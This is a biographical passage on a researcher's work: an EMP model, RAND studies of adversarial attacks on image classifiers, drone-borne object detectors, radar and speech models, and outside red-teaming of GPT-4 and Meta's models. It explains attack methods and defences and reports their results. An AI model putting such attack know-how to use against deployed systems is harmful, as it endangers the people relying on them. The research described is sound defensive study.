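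The original model, by Karzas and Latter, requires slow numerical integrals. Seiler's version, in *Calculational model for high-altitude EMP*, avoids them by using a convenient formula for the gamma-ray pulse and a small-angle approximation. Both models assume that all the fast electrons start with the same energy and direction and keep a constant speed until they stop abruptly. Both also ignore the magnetic field that the electrons themselves create.

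Hartnett describes the results as at least qualitatively correct and in general agreement with other simulations. Agreement with other simulations is weaker support than agreement with measurements, because the simulations share much of the same physics. He intends the code for public education and civil-defence planning, where he considers even order-of-magnitude estimates useful. The code calculates the field strength on the ground but does not predict which electronic equipment would fail.

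## Tests of how AI systems fail

Hartnett's RAND work on AI safety was mostly about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a trained model err. In 2019 he, Andrew Lohn and Alexander Sedlack studied how such attacks affect systems in which some mistakes are much worse than others. In medical imaging, for example, classifying a malignant tumour as benign does far more harm than confusing two kinds of benign tumour.

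### When some errors cost more than others

An ordinary image classifier estimates a probability for each label and picks the likeliest. A cost-sensitive classifier also uses a table of costs, in which C(A, B) is the cost of answering A when the truth is B. It calculates

expected cost of answering A = Σ C(A, B) × p(B)

where the sum runs over every label B, and gives the answer with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that missing a malignant tumour costs 9 units and a false alarm costs 1. If the probability of malignancy is 20%, the answer "benign" has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and "malignant" has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The classifier therefore answers "malignant", although the tumour is probably benign. With these costs, it does so whenever the probability of malignancy is above 10%.

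In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019), Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack proposed an attack that raises the classifier's expected cost instead of forcing a particular wrong label. The attack pushes the classifier's probabilities towards a point where every answer has the same high expected cost.

They tested it on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. They treated 100 randomly chosen labels as sensitive and set the penalty for mistaking a sensitive object for an ordinary one at 200. Other errors carried penalties between 1 and 5. Other researchers had already trained the target model to resist adversarial examples. On unaltered photographs, it was right 68.3% of the time and its average penalty was 6.47. A conventional attack, which aimed at random wrong labels, cut its accuracy to 57.0% and raised the average penalty to 8.44. The new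 attack did more harm by this measure, raising the average penalty to 13.94, even though it caused fewer errors and left accuracy at 60.1%.

Choosing answers by expected cost was a good defence, cutting the average cost under the new attack from 13.94 to 3.50, although accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 61.2%. The exact figures depend on costs that the team chose more or less arbitrarily and assumed the attacker knew. When the team gave the attacks more computing steps, the new one became less effective relative to the others against the cost-sensitive classifier, but it was still by far the most damaging against the ordinary one.

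These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to it. Hartnett and colleagues simulated a black-box attack by testing the same altered photographs on two other models. The average cost rose from 7.22 to 11.68 for one and from 7.73 to 12.03 for the other. The attack clearly carried over, but all three models came from the same release and used the same 1,000 labels. A real attacker's target would probably be less similar to the model used to create the attack.

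The team also treated the contest as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's average cost. They tested six attacks against four ways of choosing an answer. Some of these used calibration, which adjusts a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right. In the equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, the attacker uses the new attack, the defender minimises expected cost, and both calibrate. Calibration clearly helps the defender, cutting the cost from 4.16 to 3.39. The evidence that it helps the attacker is weak, because it raises the cost only from 3.38 to 3.39, well within the margin of error.

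The attacker in this study could slightly change every pixel of a digital image. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues had argued that many such threat models, or assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can access, are unrealistic. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack did not dispute this but treated it as a separate issue. Whether such threat models are realistic became the main question of Hartnett's next project on adversarial examples.

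### From the laboratory to the desert

The project produced two publications in 2022: the June paper on adversarial patches and a RAND report in December. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which US forces search for a valuable enemy object that the enemy is trying to hide. The forces use AI systems that analyse camera images, radar images and intercepted speech. The report excludes decoys. It also excludes attacks through a hacked computer network, because an intruder with that access could do worse things than alter images.

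Their laboratory test measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images of ten kinds of object, and it labelled 73% of new images correctly. A white-box attacker, who knew the network's exact weights, reduced its accuracy to 8%, slightly worse than random guessing. An attacker who had the training data and the network's design, but not its weights, reduced it to 10%. With only the design, accuracy fell to 15%, and with only the data, to 16%. A black-box attacker, who had neither and guessed the design wrongly, still reduced it to 18%.

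Zhang and colleagues tried two defences. In one, the defender splits the training data among several models and keeps the spares in case an attacker steals the one in use. Each model then learns from less data, and with three models, a black-box attack reduced accuracy to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model. The other defence scrambles the pixels in a way the attacker can't easily copy. It made the attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by about 20%.

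For the field test, a drone recorded 22 videos of a Jeep Wrangler on a desert property in Kern County, California, mostly from 400 feet. Some videos included printed patches on the Jeep or beside its route. The main patches were four feet square. Hartnett and colleagues tested four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector from 2015. One had only general training, and the other three each had further training on a different set of images: satellite images, photographs taken from aircraft, or the earlier RAND images of a Humvee. The general version failed on overhead images even without a patch, so it couldn't be used to test the attack. The December report covers only the other three.

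Before the field test, the team added the patches digitally to each model's own test images. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut detection rates to nearly zero, but they measured mean average precision, which falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there as well as when it misses real ones. For the model trained on Humvee images, the larger patch cut this score from 0.71 to 0.02, while recall, the share of real objects a detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch caused many false detections but hid very few Humvees. The model trained on aircraft photographs did miss almost every object, with recall down from 0.62 to 0.01.

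The printed patches did much worse. Above about 100 feet they had no effect, because the camera could no longer capture their patterns clearly. Below that height, according to Zhang and colleagues, they sometimes stopped a model from drawing a correct box around the Jeep. In the paper's example, the model detected the Jeep as two objects.

### Is the threat overstated?

In the June paper, Hartnett and colleagues call physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and say they could not find a single video frame in which a patch worked as intended. This seems to contradict the effects at low altitude in the December report. The most likely explanation is that the June paper used a stricter definition of success. A patch had to create false detections on itself or stop the detector from finding objects nearby, and making the detector report the Jeep twice might not count. A commander who wants to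 hide a vehicle would gain little from having it reported twice, so the practical conclusion is the same. "Entirely ineffective" is still too strong, especially since the same patches produced many false detections in close-up phone photographs.

Neither publication gives detection rates for the field videos with and without patches. The team judged these results partly by looking at frames, and acknowledges that some of its evaluation was qualitative. This evaluation is enough to show that the patches didn't reliably hide a Jeep from a drone at 400 feet, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

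The printed patches were also far smaller than those that had worked digitally. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, about a fortieth as wide. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. For all but one patch, the team had also skipped a training step that makes patches more robust to changes in viewing conditions. The exception, trained at varying sizes, did no better.

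The field test therefore gives stronger evidence that a patch must be very large to work from above than that no patch can work. Zhang and colleagues similarly estimate that an attacker might need patches the size of football fields, which could protect only stationary targets. In response to the objection about effort, Hartnett and colleagues conjecture that even vastly greater resources would probably not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions. They also argue that many real users will have ordinary models like theirs, trained on modest amounts of data. They do not claim that every physical attack would fail.

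Zhang and colleagues also argue in the December report that attackers need a great deal of knowledge. The laboratory test doesn't support this, because a black-box attacker did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge. They suggest that CIFAR-10's images are so uniform that an attacker can easily train a good substitute for the target model. They also point out that a real attacker would have to collect and label suitable images, which is expensive. Both are reasonable grounds to expect a different result on a military system, but the team did not test one. They make a much stronger case that it is difficult to get an attack in front of a distant camera.

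They also argue that even an excellent patch would fail against video. If an attack succeeds in 99% of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle once every 100 frames on average, or every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers only about 46 metres in that time, so software could join the detections into a track.

Zhang and colleagues say in a note that this calculation assumes the attack fails independently in each frame. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same angle, light and distance. If the failures come in runs of 30 frames, the detector still finds the vehicle in 1% of frames, but in one-second bursts about 100 seconds apart. The vehicle could travel 1.4 kilometres between them. With runs of ten seconds, the bursts would be nearly 17 minutes apart. The team's field test suggests that runs are likely, because the effect of a patch depended on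 the drone's altitude, which changes little from one frame to the next.

The radar and speech tests give mixed support to the view that the threat is overstated. On radar images, simulated reflectors placed on vehicles reduced the detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. In the speech test, a model identified speakers correctly 82% of the time. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, while added static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The sophisticated attack was at a disadvantage, however, because it was designed for a different task, transcribing speech. Zhang and colleagues also cite a newer black-box attack that worked over the air in 70% to 100% of other researchers' laboratory tests, and they warn that attacks on speech systems may be close to practical use.

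### Advice to the Defense Department

Zhang and colleagues made four recommendations to the US Department of Defense. The department should

- assess how an adversary could realistically influence each AI model, what it would cost them and how much leaked information would help
- follow academic research on attacks and work out which of them matter in real operations
- build robust models, prepare their inputs carefully and combine data from several sensors
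- pay for support teams that can quickly detect and respond to attacks.

Combining sensors makes an attack harder because a printed patch that fools a camera does not affect radar. But the sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. They therefore recommend a system that tracks objects over time instead of taking a majority vote among sensors.

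Lohn, who worked on both the 2019 paper and this project, had sounded more worried two years earlier. In *Hacking AI*, a guide for policymakers, Lohn (2020) wrote that machine learning was "rife with vulnerabilities" and that defenders appeared to be losing. He described a 2019 demonstration by the Chinese company Tencent in which a small sticker on the road made a Tesla swerve. A car's camera passes within a few metres of such a sticker, so this doesn't contradict the failure of patches seen from a drone, but it does show that the desert result can't be extended to every camera.

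Lohn also warned that developers often cannot patch these weaknesses as they would ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues, including Lohn, write that updating a model against a specific attack is "often trivial" once someone has detected that attack. Both statements can be true because blocking one attack leaves the model open to others. The defender must also notice the attack first, which is difficult when it is designed to make the detector report nothing. The two sources differ little on the remedy, since Lohn also favoured backup components and human oversight over trying to perfect a single model.

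The physical obstacles that made the patches fail don't protect a chatbot, because an attacker can type an adversarial input into it. Developers are still working on this problem, and CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system OpenAI built to search for weaknesses in language models automatically and strengthen their defences. The finding that the threat is overstated should therefore apply only to physical attacks on overhead cameras, and even there it is based on a detector design more than ten years old.

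### Red-teaming GPT-4 and Meta's models

Hartnett has also red-teamed language models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him in its acknowledgements, along with Lohn and 39 other outside testers. According to the same passage, taking part does not mean endorsing OpenAI's policies or its plans for releasing the model. The acknowledgements confirm Hartnett's claim to have helped test GPT-4, but do not describe what he tested or found.

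He probably did this work after leaving RAND. According to The Org, he started at Q-CTRL in June 2022, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and began recruiting outside experts that August. Hartnett mentions the GPT-4 work on his website's *About me* page, in a paragraph about his time at RAND. He may have grouped it with his other work on AI safety, or he may have kept a connection with RAND after he left, as the affiliation on his 2024 paper on electromagnetic pulses also suggests.

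OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts in fields that included cybersecurity, disinformation and nuclear risks. They used early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with some safeguards. OpenAI used their advice and data to improve the model, for example by training it to refuse requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. Some testers have described their work. Heather Frase tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, according to CSET, and concluded that the risks would grow as more people used it. No similar account links Hartnett to a particular test or result.

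This kind of testing can reveal a serious failure but can't show how often it would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise did not cover every risk, that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of experts probably influenced which risks they looked for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to the 2022 launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 and lists published accounts of such testing for five later models, from GPT-4 to o1.

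There is less evidence for Hartnett's work with Meta, which he names on his website without giving a model, date or finding. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's best-documented testing exercise from that period, which involved more than 350 employees, contractors and outside specialists. Meta counted how many prompts each tester found per hour that made the model break its rules. For one version, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. It is unknown whether Hartnett was one of the testers.
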